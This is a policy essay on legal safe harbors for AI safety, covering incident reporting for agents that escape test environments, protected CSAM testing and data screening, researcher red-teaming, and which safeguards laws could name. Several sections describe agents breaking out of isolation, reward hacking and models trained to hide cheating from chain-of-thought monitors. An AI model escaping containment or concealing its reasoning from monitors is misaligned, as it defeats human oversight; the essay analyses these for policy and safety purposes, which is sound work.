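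Congress can go further by protecting companies from liability, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does for companies that share data about cyberattacks with the government. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the act's protections will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends them again. A coalition of 35 industry groups has asked for an extension. Repeated short extensions weaken the incentive to report, because a company needs to know when it reports that the protection will still exist when someone sues.

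### An exemption for isolated agents

Suppose instead that a state copied the breach notification laws. It would require developers to report whenever an agent entered a system without permission, unless they had encrypted the model's weights or run the agent in a certified isolated environment.

Developers would certainly encrypt their weights, since encryption is fairly cheap and those that follow the EU's code already have to do it. But encryption does almost nothing to prevent agents from escaping. It stops a thief from reading a stolen file, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so they are already decrypted while an agent is running. The law would therefore excuse developers from reporting escapes in return for a safeguard against theft.

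Certified isolation would be more useful. A certifier might check that the test machines have no route to the internet and store no passwords for other systems. Some developers would improve their test environments to qualify, much as some hospitals adopted encryption. But because relief would depend on the certificate rather than the isolation itself, a developer might look for a lenient certifier. It would also have less reason to pay for monitoring that detects escaped agents, since it would no longer have to report the escapes.

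If such a law had been in force in July 2026, and OpenAI's test environment had been certified, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident to the state. Hugging Face might still have noticed the break-in and announced it. But it might not have known whose agents were responsible, and it could not have explained how they escaped. OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation by METR might never have appeared.

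After the Hugging Face break-in became public, AI developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms, according to Matias and Zhang. The other companies learned what to look for from one company's report, and without it their incidents might also have stayed hidden.

An exemption would give a company's lawyers a good argument for not disclosing an incident, especially if the victim had not yet noticed anything. The company could still disclose it, as OpenAI did with the break-in even though California did not require a report.

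As with encrypted data, the reports would also not show whether the protection worked. Suppose developers run 1,000 risky tests a year in certified environments and 1,000 similar tests in ordinary ones, and agents escape in 20 of the tests in certified environments and 100 of the others. If developers had to report every escape, the regulator would learn that certified environments had 80% fewer escapes. With the exemption, it would see no escapes from certified environments and 100 from ordinary ones, the same figures it would see if certification made no difference.

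This flaw is worse than the one in the early encryption exemptions. Those exemptions often covered harmless thefts, but an agent that has entered another company's systems has already escaped its isolation. A fix modeled on California's rule on stolen keys would excuse developers only if the isolation held.

Even the narrower exemption would lose valuable information, because it would cover every case in which an agent tried to escape and failed. These near misses show which methods agents try and which safeguards stop them. They are also the reports that regulators can most easily obtain by offering relief, because nobody has suffered a loss.

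### A better condition

A GovAI brief recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. It would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make plans to fix failures, and independent investigators would examine serious cases. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

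A state that wanted to test such relief could require developers to report control incidents and near misses, using the federal definitions, and then add a clause like this:

> A developer owes no civil penalty for a control incident or near miss if it notifies the state within 72 hours of discovery, promptly warns anyone affected, preserves the relevant records and corrects the cause within 60 days. If the developer took more than 30 days to discover the event, the state may impose up to half of the usual penalty. The waiver does not apply to reckless or intentional conduct, or to a cause that the developer knew about and left uncorrected. Courts may not admit the notice as evidence against the developer, but the underlying records remain admissible. This section does not limit lawsuits for actual losses.

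The clause names no safety technique, so a developer could isolate its agents however it liked and switch to a better method without losing relief. The 30-day limit still gives it a reason to invest in monitoring that catches incidents in time. Under this clause, Anthropic could have had to pay up to half of any penalty for the false police tip, because it took about two months to notice the problem.

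Keeping the notice out of court makes it safer for developers to be candid. The underlying records remain available as evidence, so a developer can't hide them by putting them in a report. Victims can still sue, which preserves the incentive to prevent incidents but also means that reporting a serious one could cost a developer far more than the waiver saves, as with the toxic leak.

So the law would also need a large penalty for concealment. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. If a developer thought a hidden incident had a 10% chance of being discovered, a fine of that size would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding it. A penalty tied to the developer's revenue would deter concealment more, and so would random checks of its test records.

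Reporting near misses could create a lot of paperwork, since a developer may run thousands of agents and people can disagree about what risk was foreseeable under the federal definition. The state could accept a monthly count of escape attempts that the isolation stopped, and require full reports only for new methods and for agents that got out. It should publish the counts so that when some companies report a new method of escape, others can check their own systems for it.

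The agency that receives the reports should probably not be the one that imposes fines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in other industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design questions. NASA's role shows the advantage of separation, but an agency without enforcement powers cannot make a developer fix anything. To address this, the receiving agency could refer a case to the regulator, but only if the developer missed a deadline or broke another condition of the waiver.

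Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in within 72 hours of discovering it, warn Hugging Face and keep the agents' records. It would then have owed no penalty unless it had been reckless, but Hugging Face could still have sued. It would be hard to decide whether testing hacking agents behind a barrier that turned out to be weak was reckless the first time, but a second case would be much easier because every developer would have read about the first.

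The relief should expire after perhaps three years unless the legislature renews it. The share of incidents discovered by outsiders that the developer already knew about but had not reported would be a better measure of success than the number of reports. Companies can file plenty of trivial reports, as EPA's experience shows. If the share of known but unreported incidents did not fall, the state would have given up its fines without learning much.

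## Legal protection for testing AI models and screening training data

Reporting relief waives a penalty for something that has already gone wrong. In a few cases, however, the law penalizes a safety measure itself, so companies avoid using it. A safe harbor can help in these cases simply by making the measure legal.

The clearest case is testing whether an AI model can generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Making or possessing CSAM images is a crime in the United States and the United Kingdom, so a tester who gets a model to produce one may have broken the law.

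### The legal risk of looking

US federal law has no general exception for safety testing. People charged with possessing child sexual abuse images have a defense if they had fewer than three and promptly destroyed or reported them, but a serious test could produce far more. The First Amendment protects some wholly fictional images. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the American approach with Britain's stricter one. The First Amendment protection is of little use to a company, which cannot know before a test whether the output will resemble a real child or count as obscene.

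Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has made the best-known case for a US safe harbor. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the proposal, which would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn made the case again in *The New York Times* in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualized images of people without their consent. In that article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argues that the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, "which frightens companies".

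Companies therefore rely on indirect tests. They can check separately whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces realistic children, and assume that a model that does both could combine them. These tests don't show whether the safeguards against combining them work. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, by the industry group Tech Coalition, advises red teams to copy how offenders behave "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries", but it is hard to do both when testing an image generator.

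Searching training data carries a similar risk. Image generators learn from billions of pictures that software collects from the web, and some of those pictures show abuse. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed examples through links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The usual way to find such images is to compute a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images.

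The federal crime of possession requires knowledge, so a developer that never screens its data can say it did not know, while one that finds a match must handle it correctly. Before 2002, the Superfund law similarly discouraged land buyers from checking for contamination.

### The UK's authorized testers

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law in April 2026. It lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, create a defense for authorized people who test whether a technology can produce illegal images, or investigate whether someone built it for that purpose. The defense can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

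The power to create this defense took effect on June 29, 2026, but it will protect testers only after both houses of Parliament approve regulations and the Secretary of State then authorizes the testers' organization. The Secretary of State can attach conditions to the authorization, charge fees and withdraw it. The regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

AI developers and charities could both become authorized testers, according to the UK government's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects only "a small number of organisations" to be authorized. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, it says the conditions of authorization should prevent images from leaking, limit each test and protect the wellbeing of the people doing it.

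The act doesn't name a testing method, so a tester can adopt a better one if its authorization allows. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers left the details to regulations because AI changes quickly. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also add crimes to the list that the defense covers, without needing a new act.

Even good testing would prevent only some of the harm. AISI acknowledges that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of models that people download and run themselves. Offenders retrain such models on abuse images and sell the results, according to a government factsheet on the act. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). Authorized testing will probably do more to improve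 mainstream products than to stop determined offenders.

### The PROACTIV AI Data Act

The main US bill deals with training data instead. Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* in July 2025. It would give NIST a year to publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets that software has collected from the web.

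Developers and data collectors that followed the framework could not be sued for finding, removing or reporting the material. They would lose this protection if they acted with gross negligence, recklessness or malice, or engaged in intentional misconduct.

The protection would matter because federal law lets victims sue people who knowingly possess images of them, for at least $150,000 each. But the bill bars a "cause of action", which normally means a civil claim, so it probably wouldn't stop a prosecution. It also doesn't cover generating images to test a model. The UK law covers tests of what a technology can create but does not mention searching training data.

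The bill could also cause some lock-in. If the framework recommended comparing hashes, a developer that used a newer method to find previously unknown images might not qualify. The bill does not require NIST to update the framework.

The bill's likely effect is also unclear. Senator Cornyn's office cites nearly half a million reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 70,000 in all of 2024. But according to Bloomberg, most of the AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon, which had found the material while screening training data. The rise therefore reflects one company's searches more than a sudden increase in AI-generated images. Amazon did this screening without the bill's protection, but smaller companies with fewer lawyers may need that protection more.

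The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to wtfvote.us, and will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

States have their own criminal laws covering these images, so a tester with federal protection could still face state charges unless Congress overrode those laws. Texas gives companies a defense for violations they discover through red-teaming, but it applies only to the state's AI act, not to its criminal law.

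### Researchers outside the companies

Independent researchers usually need permission from the company whose product they want to criticize. Official verifiers avoid this problem because the developer hires them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) explains how company rules deter researchers from testing AI models. A usage policy lists what people may not do with a model, and the terms of service make it binding. If a researcher tests whether a chatbot would help someone plan a biological attack, the questions look the same as a real attacker's. The company may therefore close the researcher's account halfway through the study, and it could also sue.

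Two US laws add to researchers' legal worries. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and a company could argue that a researcher who breaks its terms has no authorization. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, which makes this argument harder to make. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and some researchers feared that it also covered getting around a model's safeguards. Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, told the US Copyright Office that the lack of a clear safe harbor had "a real chilling effect".

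Longpre and co-authors ask companies to make two promises. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbor is a promise not to close these researchers' accounts. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, an independent body such as a university could vet researchers beforehand, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

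The technical promise probably matters more in practice. Closing an account costs a company almost nothing, while suing an academic is expensive and embarrassing.

### Who has acted since 2024

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. But Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that company policies still did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for national security threats.

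The most substantial commitment since then is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

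This is close to what Longpre and co-authors proposed. The main limitation is that the promise seems to cover only evaluators the company has given access to, based on its own criteria.

Some companies also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, often by invitation. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its clients can adopt.

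The US government has done less. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias. It also binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

The Copyright Office declined in October 2024 to create a DMCA exemption for AI research on topics such as bias. It did clarify that some common techniques do not violate the law, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls a "partial win". The clarification removed some legal doubt but did not address account bans. In the UK, a group of technology law academics asked the government in January 2026 to protect researchers who red-team high-risk models (BILETA, 2026).

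### How permission differs from a liability shield

Unlike a liability shield, these rules remove a penalty for doing something useful, and the company remains responsible for its product.

The earlier model shows why this is safer. Suppose direct testing is the better technique, with a 2% chance of harm, and indirect testing is the weaker one, with a 4% chance. Each costs 1, but direct testing also carries a legal risk that the company counts as an additional cost of 3.

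| Liability *L* | Nothing | Indirect tests | Direct tests, legal risk | Direct tests, protected | Company's choice, without and with protection | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 4.24 | 1.24 | nothing; nothing | 10; 10 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 | indirect; direct | 4; 2 |

At a liability of 100, protecting direct testing halves the expected harm, whereas the liability shield in the original example doubled it. The company still pays in full if its model causes harm, so it still has a reason to look for a better technique.

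At a liability of 12, legal protection has no effect because testing is not worth the money even when it is legal. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the NSPCC, a British children's charity, objects that testing for CSAM should be mandatory, and this result supports that objection. The UK could still require testing later, but it has to legalize the tests first.

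The PROACTIV bill is slightly riskier than permission alone because it also excuses ordinary carelessness in screening. If a developer's software missed a victim's image and the developer trained a model on it, the victim could argue that the lawsuit was about the training, and the developer would reply that it was about the screening. The bill doesn't resolve that dispute.

### False testers and excluded researchers

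The most obvious danger of a broad good-faith defense is that someone caught with AI-generated abuse images could claim to have been testing a model's safeguards, which might make them harder to convict. The UK avoids this by requiring authorization in advance, so a person who invents the excuse after an arrest has no defense under these rules. The minister responsible also promised "rigorous oversight" of authorized testers, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

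This approach excludes people who may be good at finding flaws but do not work for an approved organization. Companies and governments might also prefer to approve researchers who are unlikely to embarrass them.

Requiring advance approval is reasonable for CSAM testing, because a test can create an illegal image that may depict a real child, and few researchers have the facilities to handle it safely. An outsider who suspects a flaw could report it to an authorized charity, which could legally confirm it. The regulations should require authorized testers to accept such reports.

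Vetting researchers in advance is harder to justify for most other research. A biased or rude answer from a chatbot harms nobody if only the researcher sees it, so a company can judge researchers by their conduct, including whether they reported the flaw and left other people's data alone. Someone who only pretended to be testing would gain little from this kind of safe harbor, since it would not excuse any crime committed with the chatbot's answers. Tests of whether a chatbot will help with biological weapons fall in between, because a successful jailbreak could reveal dangerous information. For those tests, vetting by a university or another independent body would be better than leaving the choice to the company.

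## Which AI safety techniques a law could name

A safe harbor that lists a technique makes part of the choice of safeguards for a whole industry, whereas legalizing a test leaves that choice to each company. A listed technique therefore has to be good when the law passes and stay good afterwards. Four criteria help in judging a candidate.

1. **Checkable.** An outsider, such as an inspector or a court, can find out whether a company really uses it.
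2. **Measured.** Someone has measured how much it reduces harm, not just how many companies have adopted it.
3. **Hard to fake.** A company can't meet the condition emptily, by doing something that counts legally but makes nobody safer.
4. **Durable.** It will stay good for as long as the law takes to change.

Encryption of stored data is a fairly good technique for a law to name. An inspector can check for it, and if the law also covers the keys, a company can't qualify by encrypting a laptop and keeping the password with it. Encryption has also stayed in use as particular algorithms have been replaced. Its weakness is that researchers know more about whether hospitals adopted it than about whether patients were better off.

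None of the main AI candidates does as well overall, although security for model weights comes close.

| Technique | Can an outsider check it? | Has anyone measured its effect on harm? | Is it hard to fake? | Will it last as long as the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Yes | No | Yes, if the rule covers keys and access | Mostly |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Yes | Partly, against test attacks | No | The idea will, but a given filter won't |
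| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | Only with training records | Partly, in experiments | No | Doubtful |
| Interpretability | Hardly | No | No | Too early to tell |

### Security for model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. To guard against this, a law could adopt the security measures in the EU's code of practice, including the option to substitute equally good ones. Most of the listed measures are ordinary computer security, which auditors already know how to check.

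If a law required only that companies encrypt model weights, a company could comply with little gain in security by encrypting the file on disk while letting hundreds of employees' accounts open the decrypted copy. A rule that also limits access would prevent this. Nobody has measured how much harm securing model weights prevents, because there are too few known thefts to compare.

The larger limitation is that weight security protects only against theft. A model with perfectly secured weights can still help a customer plan an attack, and weight security is irrelevant once a developer publishes its weights. A safe harbor for weight security should therefore cover only harm done with stolen weights. A broader one would excuse developers for harms that weight security does not prevent.

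### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate program that reads a user's request or the model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. An auditor can confirm that a filter is running by sending sample requests, but it is harder to establish whether the filter works. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the coverage of the model's safeguards separately from their resistance to jailbreaks. A law that required only "a filter" would not require either coverage or resistance to jailbreaks.

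Suppose 100 of every 10 million requests to an AI model are dangerous. A strict filter catches 95 of them but blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, or about 50,000. A loose filter catches 40 and blocks 1,000 harmless requests. These numbers are invented, but real filters involve the same trade-off because students and doctors also ask about diseases and poisons. If a company gets the same legal protection with either filter, it has a good commercial reason to choose the loose one.

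Attackers also keep finding new ways around filters, so a filter that works this year may fail next year. A law could instead require a filter to stop a set share of new test attacks. Someone would have to keep writing those attacks, which is closer to an independent verification organization's work than a legislature's.

### Dangerous-capability tests before release

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, guide a novice through making a biological weapon or break into a company's network by itself. An outsider can confirm that a developer ran the tests and can repeat some of them. But a test reduces harm only if the developer acts on the result.

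In 2025, Google found that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model might have reached an early-warning threshold for helping people with few resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Google added precautions while it was still evaluating the risk, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. A safe harbor that required only testing would have given Google the same protection if it had done nothing further.

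A company that wants a low score can get one without lying if it tests the model in a poor setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much the setup can matter. One setting let the model GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long conversations so it could continue working. OpenAI looked for the problem because the original score seemed too low, but a company whose legal protection depended on a low score would have no reason to look.

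### How quickly a named test ages

ARC-AGI-3 measures general problem-solving rather than danger, but it shows how fast a legal threshold could become useless. The test puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup. It scored 99.9% on a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the one that preserved reasoning.

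Suppose a legislature had decided in March that only models scoring at least 50% on ARC-AGI-3 needed strict safeguards. No model would have been close to that score in March, but the leading ones would have been well past it six months later. For some models, coverage would also have depended on the test setup, which the law might not have specified. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on an adapted one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), so it would have been exempt only under the standard setup.

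Tests also become less useful over time because models learn the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies widely used to measure coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for dropping it. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the problems or solutions from memory. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct answers.

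That is about 82 flawed problems. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, so a legal pass mark of 90% would have rewarded memorization more than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, one of the first signs that it had seen the answers. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

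The replacement OpenAI recommended, a harder test of the same kind called SWE-Bench Pro, did not last either. The best models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

The EPA took a little over a year to accept a new edition of its site inspection standard, which is quick for a government agency. At that speed, an agency that began considering ARC-AGI-3 at its launch would approve it around early 2027, when the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release its successor, ARC-AGI-4.

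A law normally has to specify what companies must do, but publishing a test's questions lets developers train on them. A developer could train its model to refuse a published list of dangerous requests and pass the test, even if the model still answered similar requests that weren't on the list. An agency could publish the method and keep the questions secret, but companies would then be less certain of qualifying, and that certainty is much of what a safe harbor is supposed to offer.

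### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read this text and flag signs of misbehavior, and this often works. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, an ordinary language model was very effective at catching a more advanced one cheating on its training tasks.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning can be revealing. On hard tasks, a model with the usual design has to write down intermediate steps because it can't carry out a long series of them internally. On easier tasks, it often writes them down out of habit. Both reasons could cease to apply, since a new design could let models do long reasoning internally and training could change the habit.

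AI models already seem to depend less on writing out their reasoning. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and said the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning (*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). ARC Prize found that the same model invented its own shorthand to keep track of the games. A law could not assume that reasoning will stay in plain English, though a monitor may well be able to decode such shorthand.

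A company could qualify for a safe harbor by monitoring reasoning that no longer reveals much, which would add little safety. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a small model to cheat on programming tasks while hiding the cheating from a monitor. The monitor then flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions, a lower rate than the 2.9% it flagged among the others. An inspector who checked only whether the monitor was running would have found nothing wrong.

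*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that researchers need to make significant advances before chain-of-thought monitoring can support a robust argument that a model is safe. Listing the technique in a law now would be premature.

### What a reward for clean reasoning would do

A training run at Google shows what could happen if a law rewarded reasoning that looked clean. During training, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Sometimes the model does what researchers call reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work.

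In this run, a penalty for shortcuts also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

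The table starts from 100 shortcuts and assumes that their number rose in line with the signs.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

The calculation is rough because Google's figures come from different measures, but it suggests that counting suspicious words would have been badly misleading. The count fell by 61%, while the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10% and the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled.

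Suppose a state gave a liability safe harbor to developers whose models' reasoning rarely contained signs of cheating. A developer slightly over the limit could add a penalty for such signs to its training. It could also train several versions and release the one whose reasoning contained the fewest signs, which would favor cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal, even without an explicit penalty. Either way, the developer could qualify with a model that cheated more than before. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, and the monitor that might have revealed the problem would show an improvement.

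Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that developers show models' reasoning to users, because fear of legal and reputational trouble might lead developers to train the reasoning to "look safe". A safe harbor would strengthen that incentive by adding a direct legal reward for reasoning that looks safe.

The Google result comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. It may not have caused the rise in shortcuts, which could have come from other parts of the training.

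Other accidents may have done less damage. OpenAI found that the programs scoring its models could see the models' reasoning during some training, and concluded that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed. Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says this significantly reduces confidence in that model's reasoning. Brief or indirect exposure may be fairly harmless, but a legal reward would put steady pressure on exactly the words a monitor looks for.

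Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why. A legislature might make that policy the condition of a safe harbor, protecting only developers that never train a model's reasoning directly. This would be better than rewarding clean reasoning, but it could also lock developers into that policy.

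A ban on training a model's reasoning would rule out training that repairs the reasoning as well as training that damages it. Anwar and colleagues' repair method rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about what it goes on to do, whether that is good or bad. After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the deceptive model's cheating solutions, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The method also partly repaired reasoning that had become less complete because the researchers had trained a model to write less. Companies have a reason to train models to write less, since shorter reasoning is cheaper.

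A disclosure rule would avoid both problems. It could require developers to report how they trained a model's reasoning and how often a monitor caught misbehavior that testers already knew about. The law should not reward developers for how the reasoning reads.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a model as it works, instead of the text it writes. One simple tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognize internal patterns that tend to come before some behavior, such as unsafe answers. The main weakness of reading a model's written reasoning is that it can miss plans the model never wrote down. In principle, interpretability tools such as probes could eventually detect those plans.

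Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that interpretability would need further breakthroughs to become a reliable, practical tool for overseeing AI agents. Anwar and colleagues have since used probes to predict unsafe behavior, and found that the predictions improved after their training method made the model's written reasoning more informative. This is progress, though predicting behavior in an experiment is still far from preventing harm.

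A developer could very easily comply with an interpretability requirement without making its model safer. It could publish attractive diagrams of the model's internal features and change nothing, or run a probe and ignore its alarms. An outsider would need access to the weights and considerable expertise to tell whether the work was substantive.

A better condition would require a test of how well the tool works. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden objective and see whether an audit finds it. A regulator could plant several such flaws and reward developers whose tools found most of them. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. For now, a legislature would do better to fund this research than to name any of its tools in a law.

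### The case for naming a technique anyway

As with the EU's presumption of conformity, small companies would gain the most from certainty. A small developer can find out what it takes to store keys on separate hardware, but it may not know whether a court would consider its safeguards "reasonable".

Named techniques also take little work to enforce. An auditor can probably check in a few days how a company stores its keys, whereas the FDA's full reviews of medical devices took an average of 1,200 hours each. A crude rule that an ordinary auditor can check may achieve more than a performance rule that nobody has the staff to enforce.

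The strongest argument for naming a technique in law is that companies may now be doing little. Despite its flaws, the encryption exemption raised hospitals' adoption of encryption by about 11 percentage points. Adding a mediocre filter to a chatbot that had none would probably help too. In the earlier model, even the weaker technique was much better than nothing.

This argument applies best to smaller developers. Most of the largest ones have signed the EU's code, so they have already promised to secure their model weights and test their most advanced models. A safe harbor would mostly reward them for keeping those promises, and it might weaken their reasons to do more. As with watermarking and red-teaming, naming a technique in law also makes it the obvious one to buy. Judging by the scrubber patents, inventors may then work on making it cheaper rather than more effective.

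Weight security is the best candidate because its main flaw, the lack of measured results, matters less if the legal protection is narrow. A state could presume that a developer took reasonable care against theft if the developer met a short list of security measures or proved that a substitute was as good. An agency would review the list every year, and the presumption would lapse if the agency missed a review. A victim of an attack with stolen weights could still defeat the presumption with evidence of carelessness, and the developer would remain fully liable for anything the model did while under the developer's control.
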